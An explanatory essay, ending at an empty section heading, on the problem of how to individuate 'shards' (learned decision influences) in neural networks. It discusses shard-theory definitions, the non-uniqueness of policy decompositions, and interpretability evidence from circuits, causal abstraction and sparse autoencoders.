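# The individuation problem for shards in neural networks

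## What is a shard, and what does it mean to tell one from another?

Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out in 2022. It concerns how learning from reward leads an agent, human or artificial, to value the things it does. In their account, such an agent has many learned influences on its decisions, which they call shards, and no single goal governs everything it does. Each shard is active in some situations and inactive in others.

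In philosophy, individuation is whatever makes a thing one item of its kind, distinct from the others. The individuation problem for shards is to say what makes something one shard, rather than two shards or half of one. Coins on a table are easy to tell apart, but a neural network has no visible boundaries between its learned influences, and most of its parts feed into many others. Anyone who says that a network has one shard for juice and another for toys therefore has to explain why these are two shards, and whether the boundary between them is in the network or only in how people describe it.

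### Networks, rewards and circuits

A neural network turns input numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into output numbers through layers of arithmetic. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using stored numbers called weights. The weights stay fixed while the network runs, but the intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. A policy maps what an agent observes to the probabilities of its actions, and a policy network is a neural network that computes this mapping.

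The last layer of a policy network usually gives each action a score, or logit. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose an agent can either reach for a bottle or keep playing, and the two logits are equal, so each action has a probability of 50%. A computation that adds 2 to the logit for reaching raises its probability to about 88%. If another computation adds a further 2, the probability rises to about 98%. Both computations add the same amount to the logit, but whichever is counted first adds about 38 percentage points to the probability, and the other adds only about 10. A contribution to the logits that makes some actions more likely and others less likely is a decision influence.

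In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and may receive a reward, and the learning algorithm changes the network's weights to strengthen the computations that led up to a good result. Each time reward changes the network this way is called a reinforcement event. Working out which computations to strengthen is called credit assignment. Real algorithms do this roughly, so they also strengthen computations that merely happened to be active at the time.

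Researchers who study the insides of networks call a group of connected parts that together do an identifiable job a circuit. To check whether a circuit does that job, they ablate it, which means they remove or suppress it, often by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and see what changes. If the agent stops reaching for bottles, the circuit contributed to the reaching.

Circuits are hard to find partly because of superposition. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons by storing each property as a pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap, so a single neuron takes part in several unrelated patterns. To separate these patterns, researchers train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the network's activations as sums of a few items from a learned dictionary. They choose how many items the dictionary holds and hope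 that each item stands for one property.

### The juice-shard

Pope and Turner explain shards with the example of a baby that comes to like juice. Early on, the baby sometimes gets juice into its mouth more or less by accident. Each time, the taste of sugar triggers inborn reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that just led to the juice, such as those that move a hand towards a juice pouch in view. As the baby's picture of its surroundings improves, it can also turn towards a pouch that it remembers but cannot see, and the reward strengthens the computations behind that too. The juice-shard is the whole collection of influences that steer the baby towards juice.

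"The shard theory of human values" defines a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events", meaning that those events helped to bring the computations about. It defines a subshard as a contextually activated component of a shard, such as the computation that makes a baby grab a juice pouch right in front of it, and describes shards as collections of subshards. But the grabbing computation is also contextually activated and a product of sugar rewards, so it seems to meet the definition of a shard as well.

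The definition and the example together suggest three features that might distinguish one shard from another. The first is reinforcement history. Sugar rewards built the juice-shard, while other rewards built the baby's interest in adults or toys. The second is activation context, meaning the internal inputs that switch a computation on. These inputs include the baby's internal representation of the pouch but not the pouch itself, so an empty pouch can activate the shard if it looks full, and a full one cannot until the baby notices it. The third is causal role, which for a shard is mostly its influence on decisions. The juice-shard, for example, makes juice-getting actions more likely.

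These three go together in the baby example, so it is easy to follow but does little to test the definition. A baby that gets sugar from both juice and biscuits has one kind of reward but two kinds of object to notice and two places to reach. Whether it has one shard or two depends on how alike things must be to count as "similar", which the definition does not specify.

Other statements of the theory differ in emphasis. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), an institutional summary, describes shards as contextually activated influences on decision-making, formed by reinforcement events. In its example, a friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. These acts are quite different and happen in different circumstances, but the reward they share groups them into one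 "friendship" influence.

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, from a winter 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, makes this bundling explicit by defining a shard as the set of computations that helped to steer towards the same or a similar type of reinforcement event. It illustrates this with a tree whose trunk is the action that leads straight to reward and whose branches are actions that lead to states nearer the trunk. All the computations on one tree belong to one shard.

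The community encyclopaedia entry *Shard Theory*, in its January 2026 version, defines shards as contextually activated, behaviour-steering computations in biological and artificial networks. It introduces reinforcement afterwards, to explain how a shard becomes more likely to activate again. Taken literally, this definition would let two computations with unrelated histories belong to one shard if they activate together and steer behaviour the same way, which Pope and Turner's wording rules out. The difference is probably not deliberate, but anyone counting shards would have to choose between the two definitions.

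### Existence, detection and individuation

Whether shards exist is a separate question from what makes something a single shard. In a weak sense their existence is hard to deny, since any agent whose learned responses vary with its situation has contextually activated influences of some kind. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* accepts that reinforcement learning produces what it calls shards, but argues that for simple reinforcement-learning agents the definition is so broad that it yields few falsifiable predictions. A stronger claim is that these influences come in units stable enough to be worth naming. That claim already depends on some answer to the individuation problem, because a unit must have boundaries.

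Detecting a shard is also different from saying what makes it a single shard. Fingerprints are excellent evidence of who held a glass, but having one set of fingerprints isn't what makes someone one person. Similarly, a test might reliably find the juice-shard in every network that has one without explaining why it counts as a single shard. A good account of what makes something a single shard might also not help us detect one, if it depends on facts nobody recorded, such as the full history of training.

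Two styles of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, bear on how to tell shards apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, treats them separately. In reverse engineering, researchers divide a network into parts, propose what each part does, and then validate the proposal. In concept-based work, they start with a role and look for the components that fill it. Someone who looks for "whatever makes the agent seek juice" has already assumed that juice-seeking is one role, so finding components that fill it cannot show that it was one role rather than several. The review also warns that probes, small models trained to read a concept off a network's activations, detect correlations rather than causal variables. A probe can show that the baby's brain, or a network, contains information about juice without showing that the information steers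 anything.

### Counting, following and matching

The question "which shard is which?" can refer to several tasks. The simplest to state is counting the shards in a network with its weights frozen. Another is following a shard as the network learns. Early readers of Pope and Turner asked exactly how many neurons a shard contains. They also asked two questions that belong to the task of following a shard: whether that number changes during training, and whether neurons move from one shard to another.

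If the baby's grabbing reflex has become, two years later, a habit of asking a parent to buy juice, one could call the habit the same shard, grown up, or a new shard that replaced the old one. A rule that correctly counts the shards at each age would not settle this, because it does not match the shards at one age to those at another. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* gives an example of the difficulty. A person develops a desire to see apples, which at first leads them to actual apples. Later the person also comes to value art, and the two desires combine, so that the person buys paintings of apples. The old computation may still be intact but have different effects because the rest of the policy has changed around it.

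Matching shards across networks is even harder. Two networks that start from different random weights and undergo the same kind of training may not put comparable things in the same place, so a neuron's number in one network doesn't identify a counterpart in the other. Each network also went through its own reinforcement events. These can be alike without being the same events, so matching shards by their history again depends on what counts as "similar".

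Shard theorists have a practical reason to care about this. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same underlying process that forms human values. He compared this to copying a painting by repainting it instead of photographing it, since the repainted copy may be less exact in what one can measure but may preserve aspects nobody thought to measure. To check whether the copy had succeeded, someone would need to determine whether a value in the network is the same, or nearly the same, as a value in a person.

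### Three possible answers

One possible answer to the individuation problem is that a network has a privileged decomposition. A decomposition divides a network or its policy into parts that together reproduce the whole, and it is privileged if facts about the network determine it, independently of the describer's choices. Two researchers who knew everything about the network would identify the same shards, much as chemists with different interests identify the same elements. The view can allow some blurred boundaries, and shards within shards if the nesting is also a fact about the network. Its defenders have to specify which facts determine the decomposition.

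The opposite answer is that every division is arbitrary. The number 10 is 7 plus 3 and also 6 plus 4, and nothing about 10 favours either sum. If policies are like that, a network's computations and their effects are real, but "this network has a juice-shard" only describes how the speaker chose to divide up the computations. Anyone who holds this view must explain why some descriptions of networks seem much more useful than others.

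A third position judges divisions by that usefulness, so a division is better or worse only relative to a purpose. A flood engineer needs a map of river basins, for example, while a candidate needs one of constituencies. The facts still constrain the division, since a map that puts a river basin in the wrong place is wrong whatever its purpose. But the best division for predicting an agent's behaviour in new situations might not be the best for removing an unwanted habit, and then the number of shards would depend on what the researcher was trying to do. If every reasonable purpose favoured the same division, this position would differ little from the belief that one division is privileged. The answer may also vary between networks, and a small, simply trained one may have clearly separate parts where a large one does not.

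### The missing definition

In a critical summary of shard theory in December 2022, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out that the theory had no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying shards from a description of an agent. He was unsure how he would find shards in a neural network or even in himself, and he doubted that they were the right level of analysis. He urged shard theorists to produce a formal account, even a toy one, and to look for shards in small reinforcement-learning agents.

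Six months later, on AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Pope whether some structural difference separates the parts of a person's planning that express values from the parts that reflect habit or ease. Pope replied "Sort of" and named two main factors, whether other people endorse the tendency and whether the person endorses it on reflection. These factors may help distinguish values from other tendencies, but they do not determine the boundary between one value and another.

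In 2023, Turner reported that experiments on a maze-solving network had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of a shard-based agent. He restated the theory in October 2024. In this version, a policy depends on intermediate abstractions, such as whether a sentence is about cars, and shards are the circuits that come to influence decisions depending on which abstractions are active. This is clearer about context and influence than the 2022 wording, but it gives no rule for when two such circuits count as one shard. Turner still hoped to supervise work on a formal shard theory, and he wished he had called the existing one a "frame". He found it less obvious what the shards would be in a chatbot than in a maze-solver.

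Jacob Drori came closest to the procedure Chan asked for when he proposed extracting shards from patterns in the weight changes that reward produces. He offered this as an experiment for somebody to try.

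## Can any policy be divided into shards in many equally good ways?

In the discussion under his 2022 summary, Lawrence Chan wrote that one can almost always chunk a policy into many fragments, even the policy of a rational agent that calculates which action best serves a single goal. He was replying to a reader who said that much of shard theory seemed obvious from introspection. The reader's example was a student learning Georg Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The student learns a series of associations, each leading to the next step, and together they form a larger routine that also comes to mind in certain contexts. Chan agreed that agents consist of fragments like these, but he did not think this was a reason to prefer shard theory to its rivals. His point casts doubt on whether a researcher without a precise definition could find an agent's shards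 by splitting its policy into parts and looking for one that resembles juice-seeking and another that resembles friendship.

Chan thought the informative part of shard theory was its further claim that different shards care about different things, such as juice, ice cream and candy, but this claim did not match his own inner experience. His remark about chunking is therefore compatible with shard theory, but it implies that successfully splitting a policy into a juice part and a friend part is weak evidence for a juice-shard and a friend-shard, since other splits might have worked too.

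Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays on minds made of many subagents, made a related point in a comment on Chan's post. Chan had contrasted shards with subagents partly because a shard may be inactive most of the time. Sotala replied that his subagents could be too, but that "subagent" does not necessarily name a natural unit, so how often one is active depends on where one draws its boundaries. A subagent that handles only angry dogs is rarely active, while one that handles every physical danger is active far more often, and the same moment of fear can belong to either. In an encyclopaedia entry on subagents, Sotala also allows that a person's two conflicting "parts" may be two sets of beliefs that one system consults in turn. Whether the conflict involves two agents or one then depends on the description.

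### Mixing the pieces

The argument becomes exact once it is about logits. Write s for a situation and a for an action, and suppose that the logit of each action is a sum over pieces:

logit(s, a) = g₁(s)·v₁(a) + g₂(s)·v₂(a) + …

Here gᵢ(s) is how active piece i is in situation s, and vᵢ(a) is how strongly that piece favours action a, which is negative if the piece counts against the action. "Piece" is a deliberately neutral word, because nothing so far makes a piece a shard.

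Real networks have this form too. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that essentially all modern language models score each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word) by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. One list depends on the preceding text and the other on the candidate token. Each position in the lists is a piece in the sense used here.

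Any policy that covers a finite number of situations and never gives an action zero probability fits the formula. Each situation gets its own piece, which has activity 1 in that situation and 0 everywhere else, and the piece's effects are the agent's logits in that situation. This also works for Chan's rational agent, because even if its logits come from a long calculation about consequences, they are still one list of numbers per situation.

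A policy that has one division usually has infinitely many. Suppose a table G lists the activities, with a row for each situation and a column for each piece, and a table V lists the effects, with a row for each piece and a column for each action. The matrix product GV then contains every logit. If R is any matrix with an inverse R⁻¹, we can replace G with GR and V with R⁻¹V, and the new product GRR⁻¹V still equals GV because R⁻¹ undoes R. Each new piece is a blend of the old ones, but every logit stays the same, so every action keeps its probability in every situation. *Nonnegative matrix factorization with side information for time series recovery and prediction* (2017) states the same fact for any table of numbers that is a product of two others. Some choices of R only reorder the pieces or rescale them, for example by halving a piece's activity and doubling its effects, but the rest produce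 different pieces.

Behaviour still determines which effects the pieces can produce jointly, but not which pieces produce them. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) review a theorem about models of this form, which include language models. If two such models have equally many pieces and give exactly the same probabilities, and the situations and actions are varied enough to make use of every piece, then an invertible linear map connects the two models' internal lists of numbers.

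The theorem requires exact agreement, which no finite record of behaviour could establish. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close, by a standard measure of distance, while no linear map connects the models' internal numbers. Their construction rearranges the internal directions that represent the different answers and moves the inputs to match. If each model is confident enough in its top answer, this barely changes the probabilities. They also trained image classifiers on the same data and found large internal differences between some that performed about equally well.

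### Juice, a friend and three divisions

A small example shows how different the divisions can be. An agent can grab, greet or wait. J is 1 if juice is present and 0 if not, and F is the same for a friend. With juice alone, the logits for grabbing, greeting and waiting are (2, 0, 0), so the agent grabs about 79% of the time. With a friend alone, they are (0, 2, 0). With both, they are (2, 2, 0), so grabbing and greeting are each about 47% likely. With neither, all three actions are equally likely.

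Division A has a juice piece, (2, 0, 0), with activity J, and a friend piece, (0, 2, 0), with activity F. Division B has one piece, (1, 1, 0), with activity J + F, and another, (1, −1, 0), with activity J − F. Division C has one piece for each of the three situations in which something is present.

| Situation | Division A | Division B | Division C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice only | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) + (1, −1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
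| Friend only | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) − (1, −1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Both | (2, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0) | 2 × (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Pieces in the division | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Active pieces, summed over the three situations | 4 | 5 | 3 |

All three divisions give the same logits in each row. Division A resembles shard theory's example of a baby, with one influence for juice and another for friends. But division B also makes psychological sense. Its first piece is a general liveliness, which makes the agent less inclined to wait when there is more around it, and its second is a preference for juice over company. Someone who had only watched the agent could describe it either way. B is a mixing of A, with the rows of R equal to (1, 1) and (1, −1), but C is not a mixing of A because it has an extra piece.

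Counting pieces is one way to choose among the divisions. A preference for few pieces rules out C but does not decide between A and B. A preference for few active pieces favours C, which has the minimum possible, since every situation with a non-zero logit needs at least one active piece. But C is only a lookup table and gives no hint of what the situations have in common. With ten objects instead of two, a division like A has 10 pieces and one like C has 1,023, yet C still has fewer active pieces when they are added up over all the situations (1,023 against 5,120). Someone who knew the pieces for juice alone and a friend alone could use A to work out what the agent does when both are present, whereas C has a separate piece for that case. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders with a similar preference for few active items face feature splitting, in which several narrower dictionary items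 replace one broad item as the dictionary grows.

A's advantage of having fewer active pieces than B, 4 against 5, also depends on counting each situation once. Suppose the friend usually brings the juice, so that on five occasions the agent meets juice alone once, the friend alone once and both together three times. A then has 8 active pieces in total and B has 7, although the agent's policy is the same and only its surroundings have changed.

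### Non-negative activity

When only a friend is present, the second piece of division B has an activity of −1. This might disqualify B, because it is hard to say what negative activity would mean for a shard. Requiring every activity to be zero or more rules B out.

Forbidding negative activity still allows two-piece divisions other than A. For example, one piece can be (0, 2, 0) with activity J + F, and the other (2, −2, 0) with activity J. Neither activity is ever negative, and the logits are the same as before. The first piece favours greeting whenever anything is present, and the second replaces greeting with grabbing when the thing is juice. Excluding this division requires forbidding negative effects as well.

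With both prohibitions in place, we can sometimes prove whether a division is unique. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives an exact test for two pieces. The division is unique, apart from order and scale, if each piece is active somewhere the other is not and favours something the other does not. A passes because each object sometimes appears alone and each piece favours its own action. If juice never appeared without a friend, A would fail, because the policy could also be divided into a piece (0, 2, 0) that is active only when the friend appears alone and a piece (2, 2, 0) that is active whenever there is juice.

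But forbidding negative effects rules out influences that make an action less likely, such as one that holds a child back from reaching for a hot stove, and shard theory has no reason to exclude these. The prohibition also depends on where zero is. We can't infer that from behaviour, because adding the same number to every action's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 2 to every effect of the piece (2, −2, 0) turns it into (4, 0, 2). The rival division then has no negative numbers and still produces the agent's behaviour. So A is unique only if we can read the logits themselves off the network.

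Whether activity can be negative may be a fact about the network. A biological neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and a common artificial unit, the ReLU, outputs zero wherever it would otherwise output a negative number. Such a unit could still respond to a mixture of juice and friends. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives when it would, for simple linear networks that must encode several variables using as little energy as possible. A unit that mixes two variables needs a constant boost to keep its activity from falling below zero. If both variables can be at their lowest together, the boost has to cover both drops at once. Energy grows with the square of activity, so one large boost uses more energy than two small ones, and separate units are more efficient. If the low points never coincide,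 a smaller boost is enough and mixing can be more efficient.

Whether the most economical network separates or mixes two variables therefore depends on which combinations occur, especially the extreme ones. Juice and friends occur in all four combinations, so in this simple setting the most economical network would represent them in separate units, as division A does. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' datasets, removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate units to mixed ones. They found the same tendency in more realistic networks. One network was given an image with a single lit pixel and had to output both the region containing the pixel and its position within that region. When the two answers varied independently, the network represented them in separate units. Leaving out extreme combinations made the units mix them, but leaving out combinations along the diagonal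 did not.

In networks like these, the separation of juice from friends would be a fact about the network, and the agent's experience would explain it. But the theory describes the best possible network when energy use is penalized, and training may not produce that network. In a language model, many of the numbers that pass between layers can be positive or negative, so a ban on negative activity would be a choice made by the person describing the network.

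### Simplicity

The two ways of counting favor different divisions, so it is natural to combine them. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022), which is about learning reusable skills, relates its method to a standard way of doing this. The description length of some data is the length of a model plus the length of the message needed to encode the data with that model. In the example, if storing a piece adds c to the description length and each use adds 1, the totals over the three situations are 2c + 4 for A, 2c + 5 for B and 3c + 3 for C. A is shortest if c is greater than 1, and C is shortest if c is less than 1. If each situation occurs a hundred times, A is shorter than C, the lookup table, only if c exceeds 100. The rule therefore breaks the tie, but the result depends on c, which the policy does not determine.

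We could also compare the divisions by how simple it is to say when each piece is active, but that depends on the language we use. In a language with basic words for juice and friend, J looks simpler than J + F, which would favour A. In a language with basic words for the total, T = J + F, and the difference, D = J − F, B is the simple division and juice is the compound notion (T + D)/2. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with the invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before some date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Grue seems contrived to speakers who start with green and blue, but speakers who started with grue and its counterpart "bleen" would find green contrived.

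Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ran into this problem when dividing a policy into a goal and a planner that turns the goal into actions. They measured a division's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. That length depends on the programming language. The difference between any two languages is at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. They argued that even in a reasonable language, some of the simplest divisions are degenerate. One has no goal and a planner that outputs the agent's actual policy. Another gives the agent the goal of doing whatever it does. Like the lookup table, these fit the behaviour perfectly without explaining it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that choosing a sensible division requires assumptions that cannot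 be derived from observing behaviour.

That conclusion is about behaviour, but a network's internal structure might provide a language for measuring simplicity. If an earlier layer has one unit for juice and another for friends, a later unit needs one connection to compute J and two to compute J + F. Simplicity measured in connections would then reflect how the network is built, although the researcher would still be choosing to count connections rather than units or layers.

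### Separate manipulability

Philosophers of causation face the same difficulty with variables. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers how replacing a system's variables with a different but equivalent set affects causal reasoning. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the problem to systems of linear equations and asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help in choosing between the sets. By the intervention criterion, a good set lets one change each variable without changing the others.

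By this standard A does better than B. Taking the juice away switches off A's juice piece and doesn't affect its friend piece, but it changes the activity of both of B's pieces. A's two activities can also occur in every combination. B's total can be 0, 1 or 2 and its difference −1, 0 or 1, but only four of those nine combinations can occur. For example, the total can't be 2 when the difference is 1.

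The advantage is limited, because B's activities can sometimes change separately too. Swapping the juice for a friend changes B's difference but leaves its total at 1. This swap is two changes if described in terms of juice and friends, but one if described in terms of totals and differences. More importantly, moving juice and friends around shows only that they are separable in the world. An agent's network might still process them together. Testing the network's own parts requires intervening inside it, for example by ablation, and researchers would still have to decide whether changing two units in a fixed proportion counts as one intervention or two.

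### What follows from the argument

Two networks could produce the logits in the example using different units. The first has one unit for J and another for F, and the second has one for J + F and another for J − F. Nobody could tell the networks apart by observing their choices, but division A describes the wiring of the first and division B describes the wiring of the second.

Such differences in wiring can make two agents that behave identically in every situation now behave differently after further learning. Suppose a third network is wired like the division with activities J + F and J. The agent gets a reward for grabbing juice when no friend is present, and learning changes only the effects of the pieces, in proportion to how active each was. In the first network, this strengthens the link from the juice unit to grabbing and doesn't change how the agent behaves when it meets a friend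 without juice. In the third, it also strengthens the link from the J + F unit to grabbing, so the agent becomes more likely to grab in that situation.

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s, when John Anderson argued that behavioural data could not distinguish theories of how memory represents things, for example as mental images or as sentence-like descriptions. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion. One of the fallacies he listed was the claim that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. In the juice example, R provides such a function. For two serious accounts of a trained network, someone would have to show that such a function exists and that it preserves how the network learns and responds to damage, as well as its current behaviour.

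The chunking argument therefore shows that behaviour alone does not determine how to divide an agent into shards. To extend this conclusion to the network, we would have to assume that nothing about an agent matters except its policy. Shard theorists have no reason to accept that assumption, because Pope and Turner defined shards as computations, and two networks can compute the same policy in different ways.

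## Do methods that look inside networks agree on the parts?

Researchers who can look inside a network can read every weight and activation and measure the effect of any ablation, which they can't do by observing only its choices. This information can show where one part ends and another begins only if the network's arithmetic makes some divisions different from others. Whether it does so depends on the kind of layer.

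### Axes that matter to the network

A policy's behaviour did not determine how to divide it into parts, because a matrix R could blend the pieces and R⁻¹ could unblend them. The same can happen inside a network whose layers only multiply and add. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the example f(x) = xW₁W₂, a network that multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by another. Inserting a rotation and its inverse between the tables, as in xW₁OO⁻¹W₂, blends the middle units without changing any output.

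Applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately removes this freedom. Suppose a juice unit has the value 3 and a friend unit has the value −3. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, leaving 3 and 0. A second network stores the sum and difference of the original values instead, 0 and 6. The ReLU doesn't change either number, and converting them back gives 3 and −3. The second network therefore keeps the −3 that the first one loses, and no choice of weights in the next layer makes the two networks agree on every input.

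Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the network's own operations single out one set of axes, here the individual units. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that ReLU and two common alternatives, GELU and SiLU, allow only reordering the units and, for ReLU, rescaling them, neither of which mixes units together.

In one sense, a network with such units already has a privileged decomposition into individual neurons. But a shard would normally involve many neurons, and a privileged basis doesn't determine which ones belong together. One neuron can also serve several unrelated functions because of superposition.

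Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also contain a large space that may have no such axes. Every layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. According to *ARO* (2026), rotating this stream doesn't change the model's function if one applies the same rotation to every weight matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. This is true for models that use RMSNorm, which rescales the list by the overall size of its numbers, but not for models that use LayerNorm, another common step.

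*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same architecture but different random starting weights learn to compute the same function, up to a rotation of the stream. If so, researchers would begin matching parts across networks by learning the rotation, which they can do from a single batch of activations. The weights match less closely than the activations, because different weights in a layer can produce the same activations.

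A rotation turns every direction in the stream together. If juice pushes the activations in some direction, the rotated model has a rotated juice direction, at the same angle to the friend direction as before. A space without privileged axes can therefore still contain special directions, but researchers need some criterion other than the coordinates to find them.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

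Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The network was small enough for the researchers to enumerate candidate explanations.

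They first looked for circuits by testing whether each possible subnetwork still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted everything else, and 85 did. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates by dividing a neuron's activations into a range that counts as 0 and a range that counts as 1, and keeping the labels consistent with the gates feeding into that neuron. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

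The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. In their test, called an interchange intervention, they ran the network on one input, replaced some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of assigning neurons to their intermediate steps.

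Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful assignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several gates at once lowered the counts, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

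The circuit counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. With only six hidden neurons, 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and adding a harmless connection to a circuit produces another that is counted separately. The test is also lenient, because it shows that a subnetwork can do the job alone but not that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. Decompositions face an even stricter standard, because their parts must together reproduce the whole network, so far fewer candidates might pass. The rival gate labels are harder to dismiss, because they assign different steps to the same neurons. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

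### Maps that fit any algorithm

An interchange intervention requires a map that says which aspect of the activations corresponds to which step of the algorithm. The map may be as simple as a list of neurons, or it may first transform the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible transformation, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. Their theorem makes some further assumptions:

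- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

The perfect map relies on complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one and tested it on examples they had held back from training.

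One of their tasks was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even for models with random, untrained weights. Different sentences produce different activations even in an untrained model, and a flexible enough map can turn those differences into the required answers, so the map does much of the computation.

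Maps restricted to rotations and reflections were more informative. For the model with 410 million parameters, they came close to perfect alignment only after full training, so they distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't. In another task, a small network compared pairs of inputs, and these linear maps worked much worse in its third layer than in the earlier ones. Flexible maps showed no such difference between layers. A researcher's conclusion about where the network computes something could therefore depend on which maps were allowed.

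Linear maps are convenient, but they also match how a layer uses its inputs. A layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it can immediately use information stored along a direction. Information that emerges only after a ten-layer transformation may be of no use to the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that, at the time, there was no known example of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, do provide clear examples. Restricting the maps to linear ones is therefore a reasonable bet for language models, but it would fail for some other networks.

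### How a bigger dictionary changes its entries

Sparse autoencoders also use a linear description, but they don't start with an algorithm. Their sums have the same form as the division of a policy into pieces, but they approximate activations instead of logits. Each dictionary item has a fixed direction and, for each input, an activity of zero or more. Training reduces the approximation error while keeping few items active.

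Feature splitting follows from this objective. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a case involving base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small dictionary had one item for base64 text. Different kinds of base64 text produce somewhat different activations, so the item's single direction can't fit them all exactly. A larger dictionary had one item for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Each fits its own cases better, and the model still needs only one of them at a time. Splitting therefore reduces the error without increasing the number of active items, so training favours it, and the broad item then does little to reduce the error further.

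Larger dictionaries can also merge separate features into one item. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six items, one for each colour and one for each shape, can use two items to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine items can give each combination its own item and use only one. The second dictionary is sparser because it lists every combination, even though colour and shape may vary independently in the network.

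Leask and colleagues defined canonical units as ones that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test whether autoencoders find such units, they trained eight on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items. They also used two existing autoencoders for a Google model. They then inserted items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Items that raised the error duplicated something already there, while items that lowered it added information the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the 1,536-item dictionary had an item for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the 768-item dictionary. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

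Leask and colleagues next trained an autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 items, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The item for Albert Einstein combined simpler directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given such a list, GPT-4o mini picked the matching item out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the simpler directions accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original ones. The Einstein item may contain something that "famous German scientist" leaves out, so the experiment is stronger evidence that large dictionaries contain compounds than that the simpler directions fully describe them. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist and advised researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

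### The same data from a different start

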